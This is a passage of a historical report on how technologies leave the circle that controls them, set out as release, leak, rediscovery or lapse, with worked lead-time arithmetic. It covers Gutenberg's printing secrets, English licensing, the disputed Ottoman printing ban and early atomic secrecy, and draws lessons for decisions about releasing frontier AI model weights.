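# Deliberate Release or Failed Containment: How Powerful Technologies Became Widely Available, and What That Implies for Frontier AI

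## Four ways a technology leaves the circle that controls it

Printing with movable type, the atomic bomb, computer networks, modern cryptography and large language models each began with a few people who could decide who else got the technology. Most of these technologies are now available to anyone with modest means, and even the bomb has spread to nine states. Historians and policy writers disagree about how this happened. Some emphasize the holders' choice to share, some emphasize their failure to keep control, and others think outsiders would soon have developed the technologies anyway.

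The disagreement has practical consequences for anyone who now controls a powerful technology, especially the companies that train frontier AI, the most capable models of the day. Suppose such a company is deciding whether to publish a model as open weights, meaning that anyone may download, run and modify its trained parameters. Withholding the model would delay outsiders' access by a few months at most if they will have an equally good one by then, but could delay it by five years if they would need that long to catch up. If thieves will soon steal the weights, withholding them achieves little without better security. Earlier technologies are some of the best evidence about which of these situations is common, so it matters whether people have read that history correctly.

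### Routes and readings

A technology's controlled circle is the set of people or institutions who can decide, at a given time, who else gets it. A technology can leave this circle in four ways. In a release, those in control decide to let outsiders have it. In a leak, outsiders get it against the holders' will, through theft, espionage, departing workers or unauthorised copying. In independent rediscovery, outsiders work the technology out for themselves, with or without hints. In a lapse of control, a restriction ends because the holders do not renew it, do not enforce it or no longer think it worth keeping. The restriction need not protect a secret. Canada, for example, banned margarine from 1886 to 1949, although anyone could look up how to make it.

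A secret can escape by several routes at once. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard discovers in 1933 that anyone can make a nuclear bomb from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Szilard wants his colleagues to stop publishing, but few of them will listen unless he explains why, and explaining would spread the idea. Bostrom then supposes that the American government bans nuclear physics outside secure facilities. Expelled students guess at the reason for the ban, and some guess right. An opponent of the ban publishes the secret. Careless or disgruntled employees reveal information, spies carry the secret abroad, and foreign scientists discover it independently.

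The ban in the story is itself a hint, so an attempt to stop leaks can speed up rediscovery. The scientist who publishes on his own initiative may have excellent reasons, but his publication is a leak because the decision was not his to make. Whether a publication counts as a release depends on who had the authority to decide at the time, which is often disputed in real cases.

A route is what happened, while a reading is an explanation of why the technology spread. This report considers three readings: deliberate release, failed containment and inevitability. Knowing the route doesn't settle which reading is right, though people often assume it does. For example, spies inside the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, helped the Soviet effort that produced an atomic bomb in 1949, which suits the failed-containment reading. Bostrom, relying on the historian David Holloway, adds that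 the Soviets would have succeeded within another year or two without any espionage, which suits inevitability. The American government also published an official account of the project, the Smyth Report, in August 1945, which a defender of the deliberate-release reading can cite. These facts are all compatible. The readings differ on how much each fact moved the date of the Soviet bomb, and on whether the people in charge could have done anything about it.

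### What gets out

At least six things can spread when a technology leaves the circle that controls it, and they spread separately. Talk of "the technology" getting out is therefore misleading, because it suggests a single object that is either inside the circle or outside it.

The part of a technology that spreads most easily is its principle, such as the idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Proof that the technology works can help an outsider a great deal even without details, because someone who knows that a thing is possible no longer risks spending years on a dead end. A written design, such as a drawing, a paper or source code, shows the outsider how somebody did it. Tacit knowledge is the skill that people learn by practice and that documents do not fully convey, and it spreads mostly when people move. Materials and machines are the physical things an outsider needs. Someone who has a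 finished copy can do without most of the other parts.

A very long time can pass between discovering a technology's principle and building it. In *Differential Technology Development*, the philosopher Anders Sandberg notes that Charles Babbage envisioned a programmable mechanical calculator in the 1820s, but engineers had built most of it only by 1991. Sandberg adds that the workshops of Babbage's time could probably have met the required tolerances. The project presumably lacked money and sustained interest.

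Knowledge of how to build nuclear weapons spread, but the weapons themselves largely did not. Sandberg writes that governments could not keep the general secrets of the bomb, but the engineering was hard enough that they could restrict raw materials, processes and key components. A weapon takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and both are difficult and expensive to make. Bostrom's glass-and-battery story is frightening because the weapon in it needs no such materials.

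For software, the finished copy matters most. Anyone who downloads published model weights gets the results of the developer's data, skill and computing budget, and needs only enough hardware to run the model. Having the weights does not give them the ability to train the next model. Saying that a company "gave away its AI" could mean that it shared the weights or that it shared the ability to train models, and the consequences differ greatly.

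### How much sooner?

For any historical case, one can ask who controlled the technology, whether they decided to share it, whether they could have kept it if they had wanted to, and how much sooner outsiders gained access because of what they did. The last question is the hardest to answer and matters most to someone deciding on a release. A little arithmetic helps guard against careless answers. The rule below is a device for comparing cases, and none of the writers discussed here proposed it.

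Fix one outsider and one version of the technology. Let *r* be the date on which the holders release it, *l* the date on which it would leak to this outsider, and *i* the date on which the outsider would rediscover it. The outsider gains access at whichever date comes earliest:

access = min(*r*, *l*, *i*)

Without a release, access would come at min(*l*, *i*). So a release brings access forward by

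min(*l*, *i*) − *r*

and by nothing at all if that number is negative, since the outsider then has the technology already. The holders' lead time is how long they have the technology before this outsider gets it, and the formula gives the amount of it that a release uses up.

Suppose the holders could release the technology today (*r* = 0), a leak would come after 18 months, and rediscovery would come after 6. Releasing today would then shorten their lead by min(18, 6) − 0 = 6 months. If they instead kept the technology to themselves and spent enough on security to prevent any leak, the security would add nothing to their lead, because the outsider would still rediscover the technology at month 6. If the two dates were swapped, security would be very valuable, as the second row of the table shows.

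| Leak (*l*) | Rediscovery (*i*) | Access without a release | Lead time lost by releasing at month 0 | Extra lead time from perfect security alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Month 18 | Month 6 | Month 6 | 6 months | None |
| Month 6 | Month 18 | Month 6 | 6 months | 12 months |
| Month 18 | Month 60 | Month 18 | 18 months | 42 months |

Release gives up the same six months of restriction in the first two rows, but the technology's spread was inevitable in the first row, whereas in the second it would have resulted from the holders' own weak security. A historian who looked only at the lost time would miss this difference. If a restriction was already due to lapse on a known date, the minimum should include that date along with *l* and *i*.

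The dates also differ from one outsider to another. A well-funded rival might be six months from rediscovering the technology, a foreign intelligence service one month from stealing it, and a lone amateur ten years from doing either. A public release sets *r* to the same day for all of them, so it gives up six months of lead time against the rival, one month against the intelligence service, and ten years against the amateur. "They would have got it anyway" can therefore be true of one outsider and badly false of another. The Soviet Union had an atomic bomb four years after the United States, whereas Bostrom reports that no non-state group is believed ever to have had one.

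The dates also affect each other. Publishing a principle, or even a demonstration, brings *i* forward for everyone who was not sure the thing could work. The holders' precautions may also bring it forward, as with the students in Bostrom's story. After a release, nobody observes *l* or *i*, because the outsiders have what they wanted and stop trying. Every claim about how much difference a release made is therefore partly a claim about what would have happened without it. Some of these claims have good support, for example where a second group was visibly close behind. Others are guesses, and the readings differ mostly over these.

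### Does everything spread in the end?

Two general theses would make the guessing easier if they were true. The better known comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and later the head of Microsoft AI, and the writer Michael Bhaskar. Their book *The Coming Wave* (2023) argues that almost every foundational technology gets cheaper and easier to use and ultimately spreads widely, which they call a "seemingly immutable law". Suleyman's essay *Containment for AI* (2024) restates the law without the "almost". One of his examples is the car. Eight years after Carl Benz invented the first practical automobile in 1885, he had sold 69 of them, and a little over a century later the world had more than two billion internal combustion engines. The review of *The Coming Wave* in Strategic Studies Quarterly gives the full count as 24 earlier general-purpose technologies, all of which spread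 across the globe, with a 25th now under way. The P2P Foundation's *Technological Containtment*, a wiki page that summarises the book, lists attempts at control, none of which worked in the long run. They include attempts against the printing press, the crossbow and the flying shuttle, and the general resistance to foreign technology in Tokugawa Japan and under the Qianlong emperor of China.

Suleyman's word for what failed is containment. When applied to the spread of a technology, containment means the ability to limit who can obtain and use it. AI engineers also use the word for keeping an AI system inside a test environment so that it cannot act on the outside world. A system can be contained in this second sense even when access to it is not limited. For example, a thief can copy the weights of a model that is confined to a test environment, and a model that anyone may download can run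 in a sealed environment on each user's machine. Press coverage of Suleyman somewhat blurs the two senses. *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (Axios, 2023) explained his worry as AI escaping human control. Suleyman himself writes that he does not mean putting AI in a sealed box, although he thinks that rogue AI malware and engineered pathogens need one.

Suleyman's own definition of containment is wider than either sense. It covers monitoring, curtailing, controlling and, if necessary, closing down a technology at any stage, and it includes the technology's unintended consequences as well as its spread. This affects how he treats nuclear weapons, the obvious counterexample. He accepts them only as "a very partial and uneasy exception" because thousands of warheads are still deployed, new states want them, and there is a long record of accidents and near misses, including nuclear material that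 vanished from a government employee's car in 2017. But most of these reasons concern how safely the existing owners behave. A near miss in a country that has had the bomb since the 1940s is not evidence that the bomb spread. If the question is only who can obtain one, containment looks like a considerable but incomplete success, since only nine states have the bomb after more than seventy years.

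Mitcham and Fuchs (2024), in *AI's Wave*, point out a tension in the book, whose first chapter is titled "Containment Is Not Possible" and whose penultimate chapter is titled "Containment Must Be Possible". They add that professional historians of technology would find the wave metaphor simplistic. The tension is real, but it is smaller if one thinks in terms of dates. In a passage they quote, Suleyman also says that people can slow the wave for a while, at least in certain fields, and he places a high value on the time gained. In an excerpt from the book, *Technology's unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?*, Suleyman (2023) holds that inventors quickly lose control of what they make, but that decisions at the source can still shape outcomes. One can believe both that min(*l*, *i*) is always finite and that it is worth increasing. Suleyman does not think that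 default spread justifies publishing. In *Mustafa Suleyman getting Washington and Silicon Valley to tame AI*, an interview for 80,000 Hours, he stood by his criticism of open-sourcing, arguing that future generations of models would put destabilising tools in everybody's hands.

The other thesis is more careful and claims less than people tend to think. *The Future of Humanity* (Bostrom, 2009) calls it the Technological Completion Conjecture. It proposes that if scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease, the world will at some point obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". Bostrom argues that research priorities affect only the order in which capabilities arrive. In his view, even a neglected capability will arrive, either by an indirect route or because general progress in instruments and understanding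 eventually makes the direct route so easy that a tiny effort is enough. He compares this kind of prediction to knowing where a traveller will be after five hours but not after one.

Bostrom says the conjecture could be false. One capability might be physically possible but too difficult to achieve with any amount of effort. Another might depend on a single technology that people could develop but never do, even though research continues elsewhere.

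Bostrom's conjecture concerns only whether anyone ever obtains a capability, so one holder is enough to satisfy it. A weapon that a single government built and kept to itself for ever would fit the conjecture but refute Suleyman's law. The conjecture also gives no dates. If it is true, *i* is finite for somebody, but it could be six months or two centuries, and a company deciding whether to release a model needs to know which. Bostrom also concludes in his later paper that even if every possible technology is bound to arrive, it can matter a good deal when each one arrives and whether the protective ones come before the destructive ones.

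### The technologies nobody remembers

Both theses rely on historical examples, which may be biased toward technologies that spread because people remember those. A technology that a government suppressed or its inventors dropped leaves few traces and rarely becomes the subject of a popular history. The reviewer of *The Coming Wave* for Raspberry Pi magazine complained that the claim that containment never works rests on a handful of cherry-picked examples.

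Careless picking is only part of the problem, because the categories themselves favor technologies that spread. A general-purpose technology is, more or less by definition, one that many people use for many things, so it is unsurprising that all 24 diffused. "Foundational" has the same defect, since a technology becomes a foundation for other things by spreading. The count is therefore very little evidence of how often a technology that starts in a controlled circle stays there.

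A better sample would consist of attempts at restriction, whether they succeeded or failed. Sandberg comes closest to this. Some of the restrictions he covers fared badly. File sharing has survived worldwide prosecution, and recreational drugs have survived decades of policing. Others fared well. The recording industry kept consumers from using digital audio tape players to make high-fidelity copies. A 1995 United Nations protocol banned blinding laser weapons before any army had used them, and states have largely complied, although newer weapons that dazzle may partly get round it. Most countries condemned or banned human reproductive cloning after Dolly the sheep, and those restrictions also appear to have held. The American system of secret patents seems to have kept inventions out of the public domain, and it reduced follow-on work even on inventions whose secrecy orders the government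 later lifted. Secret patents also show the risk of arguing from famous examples, since outsiders have never heard of the inventions that were contained best.

So a universal law of spread does not survive, but there is a good case for a weaker one, based on why the successful restrictions succeeded. Hardly anyone wanted to clone a person, and nuclear weapons need large, expensive and visible plants. Sandberg generalises that bans can work when the infrastructure is big and costly or the use obvious, when few people want the technology, or when there is a single point of decision and enforcement. They tend to fail when the technology can be made in small, cheap, hard-to-monitor workshops, when the incentives to get it are strong, or when many parties are involved. He adds that none of the bans he examined was watertight. A counterexample to the weaker law would be a technology that many people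 wanted and could make or copy cheaply, but that still stayed inside its circle for a long time. Sandberg's list has very few candidates. The tape players might be one, but although the restriction stopped that device, consumers soon got high-quality digital copying from recordable discs and computers, much as Bostrom would predict. Better examples could have been kept secret, but probably not many, since somebody else is likely to discover and sell anything cheap and widely wanted.

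Defenders of the completion conjecture can answer more simply that a technology missing so far may still appear. They are right, because the conjecture is about the indefinite future, and a few centuries of technological history can hardly count against it. But the conjecture also can't be used to argue that a particular release made no difference. That argument would need a date by which the technology would have arrived anyway, which the conjecture does not include.

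The weaker law is more useful. It is reasonable to guess by default that a technology will eventually spread if it is cheap to copy and many people want it, but this is a poor guess if the technology needs rare materials or almost nobody is looking for it.

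## Printing, 1439–1727: trade secrets, licensing laws and the disputed Ottoman ban

Printing with movable metal type is a good test of the guess that cheap and widely wanted technologies spread. Many people wanted books, and a press needs no rare materials. Yet in the early 1450s only a few men in the German city of Mainz knew how to print, and they tried to keep the method secret. English governments later controlled who could print and what they printed, although the craft was no longer secret by then. Many histories also report that two Ottoman sultans forbade printing on pain of death, but it is disputed whether any such ban existed.

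### The secret part

The idea of printing was publicly known before Gutenberg had a press. Europeans already printed pictures from carved woodblocks, and German towns had paper mills. The hard part was making thousands of metal letters of equal height with square sides, so that they would lock together and print evenly. In the method printers eventually settled on, a craftsman cut a letter in relief on the end of a steel punch, struck the punch into softer metal to make a mould, and poured molten metal into the mould once for each copy he needed.

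The economist Dittmar (2011) explains in *Information Technology and Economic Change* that the metal used for type had to be strong but ductile, hard, free of pores, resistant to corrosion, and able to keep its shape as it cooled. A precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony met these demands, but the mixture and the casting process were trade secrets. A printer also needed an oily ink and some skill at the press, but a capable craftsman could probably have worked those out sooner than the metal.

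Gutenberg may not have had the complete method at first. Dittmar cites a computer analysis by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Adam Fairhall of a papal bull that Gutenberg printed in 1456. They found hundreds of different versions of each letter, which is hard to explain if every copy of a letter came from the same mould. Gutenberg may have been casting only a few letters at a time, and later printers may have worked out how to mass-produce type. If so, a thief who took everything in the workshop in 1455 would have got a promising but unfinished process.

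### What the lawsuits reveal

Historians know how Gutenberg guarded his work mainly because he and his business partners ended up in court. In the 1430s he was living in Strasbourg and taking paying partners into his ventures. The lecture *World Book Heritage. 20. Gutenberg* (2020) reproduces much of the surviving testimony from a December 1439 case. The partners had asked him to teach them all his arts and keep nothing from them, and he had agreed for a further 250 gulden each. The contract ran from 1438 to 1443. If a partner died, his heirs would receive 100 gulden but could not take his place, and the knowledge and equipment would stay with the surviving partners.

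One of the partners, Andreas Dritzehn, died at Christmas 1438, and his brothers asked to join the partnership. Gutenberg's first concern was that somebody might see the equipment, so he sent a servant to tell one of the brothers not to show the press to anyone, and to undo two hand-screws so that it would fall into pieces nobody could understand. A friend of the dead man asked Conrad Sachspach, who had built the press, to take it apart, but it had disappeared by the time Sachspach arrived. Gutenberg had also collected the metal "forms" shortly before Christmas and melted them down. The court upheld the contract, and Gutenberg paid the brothers only 15 gulden because Andreas had owed him the other 85.

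The case may not have been about printing at all. The partners were also making metal mirrors for pilgrims, and The Morgan, a library and museum in New York, warns that the witnesses may have been talking about those. A goldsmith testified that he had earned about 100 gulden from Gutenberg for work to do with printing. But the witnesses had sworn secrecy and kept their answers vague, and nobody can check the wording because the original records were destroyed in 1793 and 1870. The case is better evidence of Gutenberg's secrecy than of his progress in printing.

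Gutenberg had pledged his tools as security for a debt to the Mainz financier Johann Fust, who had lent him 800 gulden in about 1450 and put another 800 into a partnership for "the work of the books", which most historians take to be the Latin Bible. By 1455 Fust was demanding 2,026 gulden including interest, more than fifteen years' pay for the town chancellor. According to *World Book Heritage. 20. Gutenberg*, Gutenberg could not pay and lost his equipment, while the Morgan says only that Fust seems to have taken over the business. By 1457 Fust was printing in partnership with Peter Schöffer, previously the foreman of the Bible project.

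Oaths and contracts could do little to keep printing secret because the work required so many people. Gutenberg's Bible needed six presses, and everyone who worked on them learned something about the process. Two of the servants who represented Gutenberg at the hearing in 1455 later became printers, Berthold Ruppel in Basel and Heinrich Keffer in Nuremberg. It is unclear whether this was a leak, because nobody recorded whether Gutenberg, by then in debt and close to sixty, still objected to others using his methods.

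### Did the sack of Mainz scatter the printers?

In a popular story, the secret of printing escaped all at once when Mainz was sacked in 1462. In late October of that year Adolf of Nassau, one of two rival archbishops, sent troops into the city. They killed about 400 people, and Adolf expelled another 800 the next day. History of Information's *Warfare Accelerates the Spread of Printing* quotes the typographic historian Updike, who held that the sack scattered the city's printers by ruining its commerce. He thought this explained why so many of the first printers in other countries had German names.

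But some printers had already left Mainz. *Beginnings in Mainz*, a text from the Bridwell Library in Dallas, places presses in Strasbourg and Bamberg by 1460. Albrecht Pfister was printing in Bamberg by 1461 with type that had been used for calendars and schoolbooks in Mainz in the 1450s. By the same year, someone had finished hand-decorating a copy of a Bible printed in that type. Nobody knows whether Pfister bought the type, borrowed it or got it some other way, so this transfer could have been a release or a leak.

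| City | Press at work | Years after 1450 | Who brought it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strasbourg | By 1460 | 10 | Colleagues of Fust and Schöffer |
| Bamberg | By 1460 or 1461 | 10–11 | Unknown; Pfister is the first recorded printer |
| Cologne | About 1465 | 15 | Ulrich Zell of Hanau |
| Basel | About 1468 | 18 | Berthold Ruppel, formerly Gutenberg's servant |
| Paris | About 1470 | 20 | Three German printers, invited by two professors |
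| Istanbul | 1493 | 43 | The Nahmias brothers, Jewish refugees from Spain |

The sack could still have sped up the spread of printing. Most of the dates in the table fall after it, but they would also do so if apprentices were finishing their training and looking for work. Historians whom Dittmar cites describe printers wandering in search of a backer and a town with steady demand, and say luck played a large part in where they settled. Lucien Febvre and Henri-Jean Martin thought that the interests of particular capitalists, patrons and religious institutions mattered most. The secret was already out of the city before the sack, which fits this account as one more reason for printers to leave, probably a strong one for those who had lost their homes.

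At least one government may have tried espionage. According to a record of the French royal mint, which probably survives only as a sixteenth-century copy, King Charles VII ordered agents to go to Mainz in 1458 and find out about the new art. The man chosen was Nicolas Jenson, a master of the mint at Tours. If he went, France gained little from the mission, because he became a leading printer in Venice and Paris got its press by inviting Germans. In 1468 the archbishop of Mainz tried to keep some of the equipment in the city. Conrad Humery, who owned the type and tools that Gutenberg left when he died that year, promised to print with them only in Mainz and to give the city preference if he sold them. By then, printers were already working in several other cities.

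### Ninety years without a manual

By 1500 printers had set up presses in 205 of the 1,811 European cities for which Dittmar gives figures, and in 60 of the 100 largest. Book prices had fallen by two-thirds since 1450, though estimates differ and one that economists often cite puts the fall at 85%. The trade was so new that guild rules did not cover it, and Dittmar adds in a summary for general readers that scribes, princes and the Church did not resist it. Money was a barrier, since a full set of equipment cost four to ten years of a craftsman's wages if the buyer could not make his own type. But the main obstacle was the shortage of people who knew how to print. Almost all the founders of these presses were Germans, and most had trained with Gutenberg and his partners or with someone who had.

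As a result, cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press than cities far away, and Dittmar used this to study whether presses made cities grow. Comparing cities with and without presses would not settle the question, because printers may have chosen places that were about to grow anyway. Dittmar argued that distance from Mainz affected a city's growth only by affecting whether it got a press, which made distance what economists call an instrument. He first estimated how adoption depended on distance, holding constant factors such as population, ports, rivers, latitude and longitude. He then used only the part of adoption predicted by this first step to explain city growth in 1500–1600.

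His headline result is that cities with presses in the 1400s grew 60% faster between 1500 and 1600 than otherwise similar cities. This is roughly in the middle of his estimates. An ordinary regression gives 0.19 log points, or about 21%, while using distance from Mainz as an instrument gives 0.58, or about 78%. The second estimate is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% to over 200%. The advantage also came mostly from ports, and among other cities it was small and statistically insignificant. The method did pass some checks. Distance from Mainz did not predict growth in the century before printing, and the effect was no longer significant when he substituted distance from Amsterdam, London, Paris, Venice or Wittenberg. Presses probably did help cities grow, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

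The first step of his method is more useful than the second for understanding how knowledge of the craft got out. It implies that doubling a city's distance from Mainz cut its chance of having a press by 1500 by about four percentage points. Distance would probably have mattered less if outsiders could have learned to cast type from a book or by examining a printed page. But the effect is small, and distance also made travel and trade harder, so this alone doesn't prove that they couldn't.

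*A Time to Print, a Time to Reform* (Boerner, Rubin and Severgnini, 2021) offers separate evidence that skill was scarce. It found that towns with a public mechanical clock were 34–40 percentage points more likely to have a press by 1500. Clockmakers were often locksmiths or goldsmiths, who could do the fine metalwork that a press required. Rich and ambitious towns may have bought both, so the paper used past solar eclipses as an instrumental variable for clocks. The reasoning is that eclipses encouraged people to build astronomical devices, from which clocks developed.

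The first known published description of how to make movable type appeared in 1540, in Vannoccio Biringuccio's *Pirotechnia*, an Italian book on working with metals. Printing had by then been spreading across Europe for about ninety years without published instructions for its central step. The first printers' lead was much shorter than that. Strasbourg had the craft in ten years and Paris in twenty, because a trained printer was more useful than a manual. Tacit knowledge of this kind was important again in nuclear weapons work.

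Some outsiders were already trying to develop printing on their own. In 1444 the silversmith Procopius Waldfogel signed a contract in Avignon that mentions two steel alphabets, 48 tin forms and an art of writing mechanically. He does not appear in the records after 1446, and no printing from Avignon in these years survives. In 1445 and 1451 the abbot of Cambrai bought copies of a schoolbook that he described as cast in a mould. People in Haarlem later claimed that Laurens Coster had invented printing there and that an apprentice had stolen his equipment on Christmas Eve. The full story dates from more than a century after the supposed events, but some 200 crude Dutch books and fragments survive, mostly from about 1465–1473. They might come from separate experiments, perhaps by people who had seen German books.

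These cases suggest that Europe would probably have had movable type before long even if Gutenberg had failed. A delay of a decade or two seems a reasonable guess, though the known rivals left little evidence of how close they were. Inevitability therefore seems a good explanation for why Europe got printing, but where the early presses were set up depended more on who had trained in Mainz and where they went.

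### Licensing in England

By the early sixteenth century, rulers who disliked what printers produced could no longer keep the craft secret, but they could still decide who was allowed to practise it. In England, Queen Mary and King Philip granted a charter in 1557 to the Stationers' Company, the London guild of printers and booksellers. Only its members, and people with a separate royal grant, could print. The company's officers could search workshops, seize illegal books and have offenders imprisoned. The company also registered which member had the right to publish each title, so members had a financial reason to hunt down unauthorised presses.

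Licensers, usually churchmen, had to approve a text before anyone could print it. Elizabeth I ordered this in 1559. In 1586 the court of Star Chamber put the archbishop of Canterbury and the bishop of London in charge of licensing and confined printing to London, apart from one press at each of the two universities. In 1637 it limited the country to twenty master printers and four type founders. The limit on founders took advantage of the difficulty of casting type, which had also protected Gutenberg. Printers who could not cast their own type had to buy it, and the authorities could watch four sellers more easily than every place in London where a press might be hidden.

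Authors always found ways around the system. They had books printed abroad, or on hidden presses such as the one that produced the Marprelate tracts, a series of Puritan attacks on the bishops, in 1588 and 1589. The controls collapsed when Parliament abolished Star Chamber in 1641, and a flood of pamphlets followed. Parliament soon regretted this and set up its own licensing in 1643, which John Milton attacked the next year in *Areopagitica*. After the monarchy returned, the Licensing Act of 1662 restored most of the old rules, but only for a limited term. Parliament let it expire in 1679, revived it in 1685, renewed it for the last time in 1693 and let it expire permanently in 1695.

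The members who ended the Act were mostly raising practical objections rather than defending free speech. The House of Commons left it out of a bill to continue expiring laws, the Lords put it back in, and the Commons sent them eighteen objections. They complained that the Stationers' monopoly hurt other traders, that booksellers' imports were held up at the customs house, that the Act forbade "offensive" books without defining them, and that officers could search private houses on suspicion. John Locke had made many of the same complaints in a memorandum for his friend Edward Clarke, a member of Parliament. Some members wanted a better licensing law, but the replacement bill died when the session ended, and later attempts also failed.

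Printers soon set up in provincial towns such as Bristol and Shrewsbury, and new newspapers appeared in London within weeks. The government had lost the power to approve texts before publication, but it could still prosecute authors and printers for seditious libel afterward.

This is a clear case of a lapse of control, but it doesn't fit any of the three readings well. Parliament knowingly let the Act lapse, but few members were trying to free the press. Containment was still possible, since English governments had enforced licensing, with many gaps, for most of 138 years, and France kept pre-publication censorship until the Revolution. The English system ended because it annoyed enough people who had a say in renewing it, and because its supporters could not agree on a replacement in time.

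### Did the sultans ban printing?

Suleyman counts attempts to stop the printing press as failed containment, and the Ottoman Empire is the usual example. In the familiar version, Sultan Bayezid II banned printing in Arabic letters, the script of Ottoman Turkish, on pain of death in 1485, and his son Selim I renewed the ban in 1515. Printing in Turkish began only after 1727, when Ahmed III licensed a press run by Ibrahim Müteferrika. On this account, the ban held for more than two centuries, which would make it a major success for containment even though it eventually failed.

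Nobody has produced the two decrees said to have banned printing. Mystakidis mentioned one in a Turkish historical journal in 1911, but five years later Efdaleddin Bey objected that he could not have seen it, because the Ottoman archives hold no edicts from before 1553. The historian Schwartz (2017), in *Did Ottoman Sultans Ban Print?*, traces the claim to early modern Europe, from which nineteenth-century Ottomans and then twentieth-century historians adopted it. Extracts from her article, which the blogger Pearse later added to his post *Printing banned by Islam?* (2009), show that the earliest known source is André Thevet, a French priest who published in 1584. Thevet dated the first decree to 1483 instead of 1485, and in his version the sultan forbade people to use printed books, not to print them.

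Other evidence casts doubt on Thevet's account. In 1588 Murad III ordered his officials to protect two European merchants who were importing printed books in Arabic, Persian and Turkish, because some people had been seizing their goods. He is unlikely to have done this if using a printed book were still a capital crime. This does not rule out an earlier ban, because a sultan's decree lapsed when his reign ended. Luigi Ferdinando Marsigli, who spent years in the empire as a traveller and a prisoner of war and owned over 600 oriental manuscripts, expressly denied that the Turks were forbidden to print. He thought they refrained from printing to protect the livelihoods of copyists. He estimated that there were ninety thousand copyists in Constantinople alone.

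Schwartz says the decrees are missing, and in the abstract that Marginal Revolution's *Did Ottoman Sultans ban print?* reproduces, she also argues that European scholars invented the ban while looking for reasons why the Ottomans had not printed. She thinks later historians who ask what took the Ottomans so long still assume that everyone should have wanted what Europeans wanted. The evidence that the ban was invented seems good, at least enough that nobody should now cite the decrees as fact. Her objection to the historians' question is partly a matter of which questions one finds interesting, and the question of why the Ottomans printed late can have an answer even if it began with Europeans.

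Coşgel, Miceli and Rubin (2010), in *The Political Economy of Mass Printing*, have an answer. They concede that nobody has authenticated the decrees but believe that some severe restriction existed anyway. Religious scholars taught largely by word of mouth, and they also told the population that the sultan had a right to rule and collect taxes. Cheap books would have weakened the scholars' hold on knowledge and so made their support less valuable. The economists express the sultan's revenue as

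revenue = β₀S₀θe^(γθ)

Here S₀ is what the economy produces above its needs without the new technology, and β₀ is the share the ruler can collect. The variable θ measures how productively he lets people use the technology, from 1 for no use to θ* for unrestricted use. The number γ measures how the technology affects his legitimacy, and it is negative if printing undermines him. The derivative of revenue with respect to θ is β₀S₀e^(γθ)(1 + γθ), so when γ is negative, revenue rises with θ up to −1/γ and falls after that.

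Suppose printing would double the surplus, so θ* = 2. If γ = −0.2, free printing gives the ruler about 64% more revenue than a ban, so he allows it. If γ = −0.8, free printing gives him about 10% less than a ban, but limited use (θ = 1.25) gives him about 2% more, so he permits some kinds of printing and forbids others. If γ = −1.2, free printing gives him about 40% less, so he bans it outright. Coşgel and colleagues think γ was strongly negative for the Ottomans in 1485. European rulers had other sources of legitimacy by then, and so did the sultans by the eighteenth century, when they relied more on provincial notables. The theory also explains why the Ottomans adopted guns so quickly, since guns strengthened the ruler.

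The model explains why a sultan might have wanted to restrict printing, but it is not evidence that he did. For evidence, Coşgel and colleagues rely on the 1727 decree, which promised that printing would be "unveiled like a bride" and not hidden again, and on the difference between scripts. Jewish printers published in Istanbul from 1493 and Armenians from the 1560s, so presses and skills were available, but before the eighteenth century the only printed books in Arabic script were imports. A French traveller's account, published in English in 1585, also reports that Jewish printers in Turkey were not permitted to print in Turkish or Arabic.

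Pearse finds this sort of evidence persuasive and concludes that printing was banned in practice, whatever the ban's legal form. One of his readers argues that if printing needed a decree to permit it, somebody must have prohibited it. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because early modern traders often sought royal permission for protection and prestige, and nobody infers from Murad's decree of 1588 that importing books had been illegal until then. The traveller's report is harder to dismiss, but it may describe a rule against non-Muslims printing in the language of the ruling Muslims. That would be a real restriction, though much narrower than a ban on Muslims using the press.

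If a ban had been holding back strong demand, Müteferrika's books should have sold well after 1727. According to İstanbul Tarihi's *The Printing Presses of Istanbul (1453-1839)*, a history that calls the alleged bans unfounded, he printed 17 works in 12,500 copies between 1729 and 1742. His successors managed one reprint before closing, and when another official revived the press in the 1780s, his first books did not sell. Ottoman readers seem to have already had most of the books they wanted. *The Order and Disorder of Communication*, a history of Ottoman manuscript culture, likewise presents the Ottomans as knowing about print and choosing manuscripts.

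Someone who thinks the restriction mattered has two plausible replies. Müteferrika's licence excluded religious law, Qur'anic commentary, the traditions of the Prophet and theology, so he could not sell the books most likely to find buyers. And low demand in 1729 may have resulted from two centuries without cheap books, since people have less reason to learn to read when they can afford little to read. We therefore cannot settle the question from the sales figures. It seems most likely that there was no general ban, but that would-be printers in Arabic script faced some mixture of official reluctance, opposition from copyists and weak demand. How much each contributed is unknown.

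If there was no ban, the Ottoman case is neither a failed containment nor a successful one, because nobody tried to contain printing. The craft was available in Istanbul from 1493, only 43 years after Mainz. The remaining two centuries were a delay in adoption, which a formula about leaks and rediscovery does not cover. Only the 1727 licence still supports the containment argument. Under it, the state chose the permitted subjects and appointed learned men to check the proofs, much as England had done with its licensers.

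The Ottoman case is a counterexample to the guess that cheap and widely wanted technologies spread only if many readers of Turkish wanted printed books. If they did, and their rulers kept them waiting for two centuries, it would be the best known one.

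## Atomic secrets, 1939–1949: withheld papers, an official report and spies

Unlike Gutenberg, who guarded a craft that already worked, a few physicists in early 1939 tried to hide the science behind a weapon that nobody yet knew how to build. Over the next ten years, scientists published some of this knowledge, the American government released an official history, spies stole a great deal, and Soviet physicists worked out much of the rest themselves. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949. The records are far better than those for printing, but historians still disagree about how much each of these channels mattered.

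### Szilard's pact

The real Leo Szilard was much like Bostrom's imaginary one, who begs his colleagues to stop publishing. Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had fled the Nazis to London, thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. If a nucleus gave off two neutrons after absorbing one, each reaction could set off two more, and the release of energy would grow explosively. He applied for a patent in 1934 and later gave it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret. Patents normally make inventions public, so the researcher Katja Grace, in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, asked how Szilard expected this one to help. The historian Weart explains in *Scientists with a secret* that a patent was then a scientist's only way to control how others used his work.

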